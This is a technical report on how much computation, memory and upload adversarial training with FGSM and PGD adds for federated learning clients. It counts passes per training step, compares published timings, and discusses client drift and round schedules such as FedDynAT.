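# The cost of adversarial training on federated learning clients, and ways to move the work off the device

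## Federated learning, adversarial examples and the limits of client devices

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many devices or institutions, called clients, without collecting that data. A central server sends the clients a model, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted phone keyboards and photo apps to learn from what people type and photograph without uploading the text or photos.

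The finished model is an ordinary neural network, so someone can cause it to make mistakes by changing an input very slightly in the right way. The standard defence, adversarial training, takes a lot of computation, which the clients in a federated system usually have to do.

### Federated averaging

Most federated systems train with federated averaging, the algorithm from the 2016 paper, or a variant of it. Training proceeds in rounds of four steps each.

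1. The server picks a random group $S_t$ from all $K$ clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$, the numbers that define the network.
2. Each chosen client $k$ splits its own $n_k$ examples into small batches. For each batch $b$ it replaces $w$ with $w - \eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$, where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the predictions are and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It goes through its data $E$ times.
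3. The client sends its new weights $w^k_{t+1}$ to the server. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server averages the weights it has received, giving each client a share in proportion to its data:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\,w^k_{t+1},\qquad n_{S_t}=\sum_{k\in S_t}n_k$$

Three clients with 600, 300 and 100 examples therefore count for 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the new model. (McMahan and colleagues print the sum over all $K$ clients and divide by the total number of examples. That is correct only when every client takes part; with a sampled group the shares need rescaling so that they add up to one, as above.)

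The server averages the clients' networks weight by weight, so every client has to train a network of the same shape. The clients also need to start from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the result was bad. When the two had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Networks of different shapes can be combined through distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs on some set of inputs. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of federated systems that combine different client models in this way.

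In federated averaging, a client with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes over its data ($E=5$) makes 300 updates to its weights before it sends anything back. McMahan and colleagues designed the method this way to reduce communication. They expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and for many types of model they judged computation on a modern phone "essentially free" by comparison. Adversarial training adds work to each local update, so it increases the client computation that federated averaging assumes is negligible next to communication.

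### A few institutions or millions of phones

There are two quite different kinds of federated learning. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, and there are usually no more than a hundred of them, according to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022). In cross-device learning, the clients are phones, sensors and similar devices. The comparison below follows *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field.

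| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | organisations or data centres | phones, sensors, other small devices |
| Typical number | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Availability | almost always | a fraction at any time, often varying with the hour |
| Participation | the same clients in round after round | probably once per training task |
| Reliability | relatively high | 5% or more of a round's clients drop out |
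| Usual bottleneck | computation or communication | often communication |

For training on phones, the survey gives order-of-magnitude figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, over one to ten days. A phone might be available for training only when it is plugged in, idle and on unmetered Wi-Fi. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) adds that computation limits are stricter in the cross-device setting, where each client may also hold less data.

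A hospital with a GPU server can run adversarial training much as a research laboratory would, so the shortage of hardware is mainly a problem in cross-device federated learning. Some experiments, however, have used only a few clients. Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021) used two, five or ten in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, and Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used five for the opening comparison in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*. Those numbers resemble a consortium of hospitals, so the results are weak evidence about phones that take part once and do not return.

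### Adversarial examples and poisoned updates

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model makes a mistake. Colour values in an image run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit lets the attacker raise or lower every value in the image by at most 8, about 3% of the range. With colour values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.

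The most commonly reported task on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, applies this limit to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the limit allows unrealistically strong attacks, since even simple detectors recognise the benchmark's altered images almost perfectly. This is a fair point about real attackers, but it matters less when the limit is used as a common standard for comparing training methods.

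Keeping the data on the device gives no protection against adversarial examples. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (2023) found that federated models had zero accuracy under a 40-step attack, the same as centrally trained ones. Federated learning even helps the attacker in one respect. Avent and colleagues point out that the server broadcasts the model, so anyone who controls a client may have the weights (white-box access) and can compute a damaging change directly.

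The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks by when they happen. Evasion attacks use adversarial examples after deployment and do not change the model. Poisoning attacks take place during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training examples, while in model poisoning, the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Model poisoning is most prevalent in federated learning, where a malicious client can send the server bad weights.

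Poisoned updates and adversarial examples require different defences. Against poisoned updates, the server can replace the weighted average with a rule that a few extreme values cannot shift far, such as the geometric median. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) states that the geometric median tolerates up to half of the clients being malicious. But if all the clients are honest and train on unmodified data, each of their models is vulnerable to adversarial examples, and there is no reason to expect their median to be any safer. Adversarial training does not stop a dishonest client from sending arbitrary weights. Avent and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could combine the two threats by poisoning the training to weaken the adversarial training itself.

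The term "robustness" can be confusing because researchers use it in work on both federated learning and adversarial examples, often for different attacks. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveys a field in which the threats to model performance arise mostly during training. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, the server does learn from its own dataset, but the purpose is to defend against malicious clients, not adversarial examples. Readers looking for protection from adversarial examples therefore have to check which attack a paper addresses.

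### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to $x that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimisation finds weights that keep the average loss over the data small under that attack. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. For each batch, it makes adversarial versions of the inputs against the current weights, then takes an ordinary gradient step on those versions. Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a deep network, so programs approximate it with one gradient step in the fast gradient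 sign method (FGSM) or several in projected gradient descent (PGD).

Adversarial examples made in advance are inadequate because the model's weights change during training. Shah and colleagues cite earlier findings that only examples made late in training are effective against the final model.

If the loss is small for every permitted change, no permitted attack succeeds. This guarantee does not extend to other changes, and Avent and colleagues note that adversarial training typically helps only against the type of perturbation used in it. Mądry and colleagues found that a network must be significantly larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify unmodified images.

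Adversarially trained models are judged by their clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy, which many papers call "natural" accuracy, is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, or "adversarial" accuracy, is the share that it classifies correctly after an attack has altered them, and it means little unless the attack and its limit are stated. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, which used PGD as the attack throughout, a small network trained centrally on unmodified images reached 88% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training of the same network gave 75% and 42%, so clean accuracy fell by 13 points even without federated learning.

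### Why the work went to the client

Zhu and colleagues credit Zizzo and colleagues (2020) with the first attempt at federated adversarial training. The design follows almost directly from the formula once the data sit with $K$ clients. Writing $D_k$ for the examples of client $k$, and $n$ for the number of examples in all, the objective becomes

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\Bigg[\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigg]$$

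Each maximisation needs one example, its label and the current weights. The server already sends the weights to the client in every round, but the example and label never leave the client, so the attack must run there unless the server trains on other data. In the resulting scheme, the client makes adversarial examples from its own data, trains on them and returns its weights, and the server averages as before. Recent work still uses this scheme. *SAFE* (2026), on brain-computer interfaces, lists the same three steps.

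Averaging clients' models carries over their robustness, at least in easy conditions. Shah and colleagues adversarially trained two models from a common start on evenly mixed parts of CIFAR-10. The average of the two had a lower loss than either model on the whole training set, for both unmodified and adversarial images. With five clients and evenly mixed data, the federated model reached 74.5% accuracy on unmodified images and 42% on adversarial ones, about the same as central training.

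Real clients seldom hold evenly mixed data. Label skew means that clients hold different mixes of classes, and researchers simulate it to different degrees. McMahan and colleagues sorted handwritten digits by label and divided them so that most clients had only two of the ten digits. Shah and colleagues used a milder skew, splitting CIFAR-10 among five clients so that each held 92% of the images of two classes and 2% of the images of each of the others.

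Even that reduced the five-client model to 67% clean and 36% robust accuracy. In the same study, on a dataset of handwritten characters, clean accuracy stayed at 84% under skew while robust accuracy fell from 72% to 58%, a loss that measuring clean accuracy alone would have missed. *CalFAT*, a study of label skew, also reports unstable training and a loss of clean accuracy.

The many local updates are probably the reason. The split objective is exact only while every client attacks the same weights $w$. After a few dozen updates, each client is attacking its own version of the model with examples fitted to its own data, and the clients' models drift apart. Zhu and colleagues measured this drift and found that it grew with the strength of the attack. The private examples are available only on the client, but an attack computed there is based on an unrepresentative sample of the data.

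### Data on one side, computing power on the other

In federated learning, the server typically sits in a data centre, with fast processors, ample memory and mains power, but holds none of the private data. The client holds the data but has few of these resources. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports from Google's experience that the computation and memory of phones have become the main bottleneck for training large models across devices, and that systems in practical use reliably train models with only up to millions of parameters. The 2016 assumption that the computational burden on the phone is negligible no longer holds for large models, even without adversarial training.

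Adversarial training makes each of these limits more of a problem. Avent and colleagues warned early that making adversarial examples might worsen shortages of memory and power on devices. They also noted that adversarial training can need many passes through the data before it yields much robustness, while a phone's examples may get only a few. Adversarial training also calls for a larger network, which may not fit into a device's working memory. Tang and colleagues explain that a device can still train such a network by moving parts of it to and from storage, which is called memory swapping. But swapping is slow, and it has to be repeated for each additional pass through the network that adversarial training requires.

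Battery life is a less direct constraint for a phone that trains only while charging. The phone does not run flat, but it has limited time to train, and it drops out of the round if its owner unplugs it or picks it up. A longer local job makes this more likely. A sensor without a charger has to run the extra computation on its battery.

The rule that private data stay on the device is under discussion. Daly and colleagues propose defining federated learning by the client's control over its data and over the computations that may use them. This definition would allow private data to be held in secured cloud hardware, provided that access is verifiably limited to particular computations. The work on federated adversarial training described here keeps to the older rule, so a server that does the adversarial training itself must get its data from a source other than the clients' devices.

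## How FGSM and PGD add computation to each training step

In adversarial training, a client generates adversarial examples against its current model before each weight update. Each attack step needs a new gradient, which requires a full forward and backward pass through the network. With several attack steps, most of the client's computation goes into generating these examples.

A forward run computes the network's predictions for a batch of inputs, and then the loss. A backward run, or backpropagation, works back through the layers from the loss to compute gradients, which measure how the loss would change if a weight or input value changed slightly. This report measures computation in passes, where one pass is one forward and one backward run over a batch. Clean training, meaning training on unmodified data, uses the gradient with respect to the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed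 and uses the gradient with respect to the input, such as the pixel values of an image.

### FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(w;x,y)\big)$$

The sign is $+1$ for a pixel where a higher value raises the loss and $-1$ where it lowers the loss, so every pixel moves by the full limit $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This rule comes from treating the loss as linear near $x$. If $g$ is the gradient, a change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. With each $\delta_i$ confined to $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$, the increase is largest when $\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$, which raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Because an image has thousands of pixels,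 tiny changes to each one can together raise the loss by a large amount.

FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly for logistic regression, which has a single layer. In a deep network the loss curves, so the best direction at $x$ may no longer be the best one a distance $\varepsilon$ away, but FGSM is still strong enough to be useful. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at a generous limit of 0.25, and that training on such examples reduced this to 17.9%. They tested with the same one-step attack they used in training, so the result doesn't measure accuracy against stronger attacks.

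### PGD

Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient after each. It starts from a random point within the limit:

$$x^{0}=x+u,\quad u_i\sim\mathcal U[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$$

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(w;x^{t},y)\big)\Big),\quad t=0,\dots,s-1$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the limit to the nearest permitted one. For the limit used here, it clips each pixel to the range $[x_i-\varepsilon, x_i+\varepsilon]$ and to the valid range of colour values. PGD-$s$ is the attack with $s$ steps.

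Suppose a pixel has value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and can change by at most 8. FGSM moves it to 92 or 108 in one step. PGD with steps of 2 might start at 105, then move to 107 and 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have changed, the next step moves the pixel back to 106.

Mądry and colleagues print a PGD formula that takes the gradient at the original $x$ in every step. Read literally, the formula would give the same direction in all $s$ steps and need only one gradient. The gradient should be taken at the current point $x^t$, as in the version in *SAFE*, so PGD requires a lot of computation because it needs a new gradient at each step.

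Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points around the same image. The loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and the final losses were similar across starting points. This supports the usual practice of training with one random start and a modest number of steps. Trying $R$ starts and keeping the result with the highest loss would take $R$ times as many attack steps.

### Counting the passes

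Here are the three kinds of training step, for a batch of images `x` with labels `y` and pixel values between 0 and 1.

```
CLEAN STEP
  loss = L(w, x, y)                     # forward run 1
  h    = gradient of loss in w          # backward run 1
  w    = w - eta * h

FGSM STEP
  loss = L(w, x, y)                     # forward run 1
  g    = gradient of loss in x          # backward run 1
  z    = clip(x + eps * sign(g), 0, 1)
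  loss = L(w, z, y)                     # forward run 2
  h    = gradient of loss in w          # backward run 2
  w    = w - eta * h

PGD-s STEP
  z = clip(x + random(-eps, eps), 0, 1)
  repeat s times:
    loss = L(w, z, y)                   # forward runs 1 to s
    g    = gradient of loss in z        # backward runs 1 to s
    z    = z + alpha * sign(g)
    z    = clip(z, x - eps, x + eps)
    z    = clip(z, 0, 1)
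  loss = L(w, z, y)                     # forward run s+1
  h    = gradient of loss in w          # backward run s+1
  w    = w - eta * h
```

Clean training takes 1 pass per batch, FGSM training takes 2 and PGD-$s$ training takes $1+s$. The random start, the sign and the clipping operate on each pixel only once or twice, so they add negligible computation compared with a pass through a deep network.

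Suppose a client holds 500 images and trains in batches of 50. One epoch, or one trip through its data, has 10 batches, so clean training takes 10 passes. With PGD-10, each batch takes 11 passes and the epoch takes 110. The client still updates its weights ten times. The other 100 passes generate 500 adversarial images, which the client uses once and discards. If each round has five local epochs, the client runs 550 passes before it sends anything back to the server.

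Many papers give the multiplier as $s$ instead of $1+s$. *Fast is better than free* (2020), for example, describes PGD training as slower by a factor equal to the number of steps. The difference is small at $s=10$, but at $s=1$ the shorthand would imply that FGSM training takes the same amount of computation as clean training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses $1+s$, which gives 2 times the usual number of backward passes for FGSM, 3 times for two PGD steps and 4 times for three.

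A training method can need more passes than its attack alone requires. *SAFE* uses FGSM because clients have limited computing power, but it also perturbs the weights before each update to make the model more robust. Finding that perturbation takes another gradient, which brings the total to 3 passes per batch, the same as training with PGD-2.

### Attacking only part of each batch

A client can attack a fraction $r$ of each batch and leave the other images unmodified. The attack then takes $s$ passes over a share $r$ of the images, and the training pass still covers the whole batch:

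$$\text{cost relative to clean training}=1+rs$$

*Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2026) used this count for a federated system of five clients that trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. Each client replaced half of every batch with PGD-7 examples, made with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. With $r=0.5$ and $s=7$, the multiplier is $1+0.5\times7=4.5$. It would be 8 if each client attacked the whole batch.

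The 4.5 figure is a calculation that Aldahdooh and colleagues call approximate. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which is not about federated learning, divides the number of epochs by the same expression so that training with adversarial images takes no more computation than clean training.

The formula holds when adversarial images replace clean ones. If a client adds them to the batch instead, the training pass also gets larger, and the total becomes $1+r+rs$. Keeping every clean image and adding a PGD-7 copy of each therefore takes 9 passes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way with FGSM, averaging the loss on each clean example with the loss on its adversarial version. When the attack is a single step from the clean image, one backward run on the clean images can supply both the input gradient for the attack and the weight gradient for the clean half of the loss. Sharing this run reduces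 the total from 3 passes to 2.

### A finer count

Counting an attack step as a full training step, as the simple count does, overestimates the added computation because an attack step doesn't require weight gradients.

*Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (Bu, 2022) splits a layer's work into three matrix multiplications of about the same size. The forward pass multiplies the layer's input by its weights. The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the weights to get the gradient for the layer below (the activation gradient), then by the layer's stored input to get the weight gradient. For a batch of $B$ examples with $T$ positions each (such as words in a sentence or locations in an image) and a layer with $M$ weights, each multiplication takes about $2BTM$ operations.

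Call the cost of a forward run over the batch $F$. A training step needs all three parts and costs $3F$. An attack step needs the forward run and the activation gradients, since these carry the signal down to the pixels, and costs $2F$. The multiplier for PGD-$s$ is then

$$\frac{3F+2Fs}{3F}=1+\frac{2s}{3}$$

or $1+2rs/3$ when the client attacks a fraction $r$ of the batch.

| Attack steps $s$ | Simple count, $1+s$ | Without weight gradients, $1+2s/3$ |
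|---|---|---|
| 1 (FGSM) | 2 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.67 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.67 |

For the client with 500 images, an epoch of PGD-10 falls from the equivalent of 110 passes to about 77, and the vision-transformer estimate would fall from 4.5 to 3.33. The saving cannot exceed a third of the total, however many steps the attack has.

Both counts leave out some details that matter more for small models. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI counted the operations in several kinds of network and found that a backward run typically takes twice as much computation as a forward run, in line with the $3F$ above. In clean training, however, the first layer's backward run takes only as much computation as its forward run, because clean training doesn't need the gradient for the image, while an attack does. If the first layer accounts for a share $\varphi$ of the forward computation,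 clean training takes $(3-\varphi)F$ and the multiplier becomes $1+2s/(3-\varphi)$. This hardly matters in a deep network, but in a shallow one with a large input, nearly all the computation may be in the first layer, and the multiplier rises back toward $1+s$.

Updating the weights reduces the attack's relative overhead, because the client does it once per batch regardless of the number of attack steps. According to Epoch AI, plain gradient descent takes 2 operations per weight, and Adam, a popular alternative, takes about 18. In a fully connected layer, a forward run takes 2 operations per weight for each example. With batches of 10, an Adam update therefore adds about $0.9F$ to both clean and adversarial training steps. In convolutional layers, the update is negligible because each weight is used at many places in the image.

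### What timings show

Bu timed how much faster PGD runs when it skips the weight gradients, using a 50-step attack against ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on a Tesla T4 graphics card. For sixteen images, the time fell from 6.89 to 4.74 seconds in one software library. Across six libraries, the attack ran 1.36 to 1.48 times as fast, against 1.5 in theory. These timings are good evidence for the finer count of the attack's computation, but they do not test the comparison with a clean training step, which also involves loading data and updating weights.

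A second set of timings does compare the two, and comes out lower than either formula. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed PGD training on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with an RTX 3090 graphics card and batches of 30. An epoch took 7.8 seconds with one attack step, 32.3 with ten and 110.5 with forty. They fitted a straight line to the times:

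$$T(s)\approx 5.4+2.65\,s\ \text{seconds}$$

The 5.4 seconds represent an epoch of clean training, so each attack step added about 0.49 of a clean epoch, compared with 1 in the simple count and 0.67 in the finer one. PGD-10 took about 6 times as long as clean training, rather than 11 or 7.67 times. This is probably because a small network on a fast card finishes its arithmetic quickly, so overhead incurred once per batch, such as fetching images and updating weights, takes up a larger share of the clean epoch.

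Because training time grows linearly with the number of attack steps, someone planning a federated system can estimate it for any number of steps from two short timings on the actual device, one of clean training and one with a few attack steps. The 0.49 figure comes from one network on one desktop graphics card and may differ on a phone.

Federated timings can be harder to use. Singh, Roy and So (2025) trained an intrusion detector for industrial networks on Raspberry Pi clients, using adversarial examples for 30% of the data. Their paper, *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, reports that adversarial training accounted for 6.9 seconds of a 28.2-second round. But the examples could come from FGSM or PGD, which require very different amounts of computation. The timings are also inconsistent. The paper says the round is 97% longer than one of plain federated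 averaging, which would mean almost 14 extra seconds, but the additions it lists total 10.4 seconds.

### Mistakes that lose the saving

Automatic differentiation software computes weight gradients by default, so a client avoids that work during the attack only if its program turns them off. In PyTorch, the most widely used framework, the program marks the weights as not needing gradients, runs the attack, restores the weights' settings and then does the training pass. Bu's code records each weight's original setting first so that frozen layers don't start training.

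Switching off the weight gradients saves computation only if it is done before the forward pass, because PyTorch records during that pass what the backward pass will need. Several of the attack libraries that Bu tested already requested only the input gradient, and they still ran faster when he switched off the weight gradients beforehand. He used PyTorch 1.12, from 2022, so a current version may behave differently. A quick timing test would show whether it does.

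Computing weight gradients during the attack can also corrupt training, because PyTorch adds new gradients to any it has already stored. If the program does not clear the attack's gradients before the training pass, the weight update includes gradients from the intermediate adversarial images.

Two other easy mistakes add computation. Running an extra forward pass after each attack step, perhaps to log how many images fool the model, adds another $F$, bringing each step back to $3F$. If a program attacks the whole batch and then keeps only half of the results, the computation is $1+s$, even though $r$ is set to $0.5$.

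### Why more processors do not shorten the attack

As Johnson and Rim point out, each attack step needs the perturbation that the previous step produced, so the steps have to run one after another. The second gradient is computed at $x^1$, which does not exist until the first backward run has finished. A device can process the images of a batch in parallel, and could do the same with several random starts, but PGD-10 training still needs eleven forward and eleven backward runs in sequence for every update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that fully training one large image classifier on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7 took about four days on a Titan X graphics card.

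For the same reason, attacking half of each batch reduces the number of images in each attack run but not the number of runs in sequence. Whether this halves the attack time depends on how busy the processor already was. In Bu's tests with ResNet50, the time rose almost in proportion to the number of images, from 2.06 seconds for 4 images to 3.99 seconds for 8. A small network that leaves much of a processor idle would gain less, and its measured step time would be more than $1+rs$ times that of ordinary training.

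Using fewer attack steps shortens the sequence, and FGSM uses only one. But training on single-step examples risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model loses its resistance to stronger attacks.

### Memory and upload

During a forward pass, the device stores the output of each layer because the backward pass needs it. These stored activations often take up more memory than the weights. In PGD, the program can discard them once the backward pass has produced the input gradient, then reuse the space in the next attack step. It carries forward only the perturbed batch, which is no larger than the original. Peak memory use is therefore about the same for PGD-10 as for clean training with the same network and batch size.

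An attack step may need slightly less memory than a training pass, because it doesn't compute weight gradients and so doesn't have to store the input of every layer. Bu measured a reduction of about 5% for the attack. The final training pass still has to store all of these inputs, so the client's peak memory doesn't change. Memory does grow with $s$ if the program keeps the records of earlier steps, for example by telling PyTorch to retain them after the backward pass and keeping each step's loss in a list.

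Peak memory use can be too high even when it stays constant. GPU memory limited Aldahdooh and colleagues to batches of 24 images. If a model does not fit in memory at all, swapping adds time to every attack step.

Adversarial training does not change the size of each upload, because the client sends back only the model's weights and the attack adds none. The adversarial images and their gradients stay on the device. At 4 bytes per weight, the smallest standard vision transformer in Aldahdooh and colleagues' study, with 22 million weights, requires an 84 MiB upload each round, and the largest model, with 86.5 million, requires 330 MiB. Compressing these uploads does not reduce the added computation within a round. Total upload over the training run rises only if adversarial training needs more rounds or a larger network. Aldahdooh and colleagues concluded that the workload of their own system,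 with 4.5 times the local computation and uploads of this size, suits institutions rather than phones.

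## Estimating the full cost on a device

The number of passes per batch is only one factor in what adversarial training costs a client. The client repeats the training step for every batch, epoch and round, and its device must have enough memory to run the step at all. Take a client with $n$ examples that trains in batches of $B$ for $E$ local epochs and joins $R$ rounds. If a training step costs $m$ times as much as a clean one (for example $1+rs$), then

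$$\text{passes}=R\,E\,\lceil n/B\rceil\,m,\qquad \text{upload}=4PR\ \text{bytes}$$

for a network with $P$ weights of 4 bytes each. Multiplying the passes by the seconds or joules that the device needs for a clean step gives a first estimate of time or energy. *A first look into the carbon footprint of federated learning* (2021) uses the same kind of accounting. It multiplies the time per epoch by the number of rounds, and the energy per device by the number of clients in each round.

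When the server samples its clients, $R$ is much smaller than the total number of rounds. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the server picks 10 of 100 clients in each of 500 rounds, so a client joins 50 rounds on average and makes 30 weight updates in each. PGD-10 therefore takes 16,500 passes, compared with 1,500 for clean training over the same rounds.

Adversarial training raises $m$, but it can also raise $R$ and $P$, and the increases multiply.

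### More rounds

Shah and colleagues compared clean and adversarial training for five clients with label skew, using a small convolutional network, PGD-10 and one local epoch per round. Clean training converged within 300 rounds, while adversarial training took about 800.

If a step takes 8 times as much computation, as with PGD-7 on whole batches, and the number of rounds grows from 300 to 800, the total computation is $8\times 800/300\approx 21$ times that of clean training. This estimate is illustrative because it combines separate sources: the 8 is a count of passes for PGD-7, and the numbers of rounds come from a single network trained with PGD-10. For PGD-10, the total is about 29 times that of clean training.

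The ratio of 800 to 300 will not hold everywhere. With a larger network, VGG-9, the same five clients needed about 300 rounds of adversarial training, and on handwritten characters they needed 150. The number of rounds also rose steeply with the number of clients. On handwritten characters it went from 40 with two clients to 250 with ten, and the small CIFAR-10 network had not converged after 1,400 rounds with ten. Part of this increase comes from how Shah and colleagues divided the data. When there were more clients, each had fewer images, and so made fewer updates per round, and its images were concentrated in fewer classes.

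Label skew slows clean training too. In the carbon-footprint study, federated averaging on CIFAR-10 with one local epoch took 480 rounds on evenly mixed data and more than 2,000 on skewed data. A fair estimate of the rounds added by adversarial training therefore requires a clean run and an adversarial run on the same data split.

### Why the clients drift further apart

Zhu and colleagues attribute the slow convergence to the inner maximisation, which widens the differences between clients because each one attacks its own biased model. In their experiments, robust accuracy fell late in training, more than it did in central training, so extra rounds can make the model less robust.

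Shah and colleagues found the same tendency with a different measure. The internal representations of two clients' networks were less alike after adversarial training than after clean training, especially in the layers near the output. Both studies show that drift and poor robustness occur together, but Zhu and colleagues present the causal link as a conjecture.

Slack Federated Adversarial Training changes only the server's averaging. It gives more weight to the clients with the lowest adversarial loss, on the reasoning that a high loss marks a strongly biased update. With a typical setting, a favoured client's weight relative to the others is 1.2 times what it would otherwise be. On skewed CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 58.1% to 63.4% and robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 32.6% to 37.1%. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of stronger attacks, robust accuracy rose less, from 29.2%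 to 31.7%. Favouring the high-loss clients instead made the results worse, which fits that reasoning.

The client's only extra task is to report its loss, so the method adds almost no work on the device. However, a client with unusual or difficult data may also have a high loss, and its data would then count for less in the shared model.

### Fewer rounds with more work in each

A client can do more local epochs between uploads, but in adversarial training this has a price. When Shah and colleagues raised $E$ from 1 to 5 or 20, robust accuracy climbed much faster at first and then dropped significantly as training went on. Their remedy, FedDynAT, starts with many local epochs and reduces the number over time:

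$$E_t=\big\lceil E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F\rfloor}\big\rceil$$

One FedDynAT schedule sets $E_0=50$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $F=5$, so clients do 50 epochs in each of the first five rounds, 25 in each of the next five, then 13 (12.5 rounded up), and so on down to one. FedDynAT also adds a penalty to each client's loss for moving weights that matter to the other clients. This requires every client to upload an importance value along with each weight.

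| Network, five clients | FedDynAT: rounds | Clean / robust accuracy | One local epoch: rounds | Clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 66.8% / 35.9% | 800 | 67.5% / 36% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 69.1% / 35.6% | 300 | 69% / 35.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 50 | 83.5% / 58% | 150 | 83.5% / 58% |

The method reaches nearly the same accuracy in between an eighth and a third of the rounds. Most of the benefit seems to come from the schedule, since the small network reached 66.8% clean and 35% robust accuracy in 100 rounds with ordinary averaging and no penalty. The penalty mattered more with ten clients, where it raised robust accuracy from 31.4% to 33.3%.

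Computation falls much less than the number of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the schedule above totals about 575 local epochs, compared with 800 for 800 rounds of one epoch each. If the small network's 100-round run used a schedule like this, the clients did only about 28% less computation. The amount of data they uploaded fell by a factor of four with the penalty, because the importance values double the size of each upload, and by a factor of eight without it.

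The early rounds would be hard to complete on a phone. The client with 500 images in batches of 50 needs 5,500 passes for a round of 50 epochs with PGD-10, and must finish them before the owner unplugs the phone. The penalty also uses information from the other clients' previous round. Shah and colleagues had the same few clients in every round, so their results apply best to institutions with slow connections.

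### What fills the memory

A training step keeps four kinds of data in memory: the weights, their gradients, the optimiser state and the activations. The optimiser state consists of running averages that some update rules store for each weight. Plain gradient descent stores none, gradient descent with momentum stores one and Adam stores two. With $q$ such values per weight and $A$ bytes of activations per example, the memory needed is roughly

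$$4P(2+q)+BA\ \text{bytes}$$

The first term depends on the network and the optimiser, and the second grows with the batch size. For a vision transformer with 22 million weights trained with Adam, the first term is about 350 MB.

Tang and colleagues estimate that training VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 64 takes 302 MB of memory, and that training ResNet34 on larger photographs with batches of 32 takes 1,130 MB. In VGG16, the first two layers need 55.8 MB, almost all of it for activations, since they have only about 39,000 weights. The eleventh and twelfth layers need 59.3 MB, of which 57 MB stores their roughly 4.7 million weights and the associated gradients and momentum. A smaller batch therefore saves memory mainly in the early layers, while a simpler optimiser saves it mainly in the late ones. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) instead stores the optimiser state in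 compressed form.

A phone with 4 GB of memory may not have 302 MB free for training, because other programs are running. Tang and colleagues assume that between 0 and 20% of a device's memory is free for training at any moment, so a device with 1 GB never has more than about 200 MB. How often the shortage arises depends heavily on this assumption. Formulas of this kind also leave out the memory that the training software itself occupies, so they underestimate the total.

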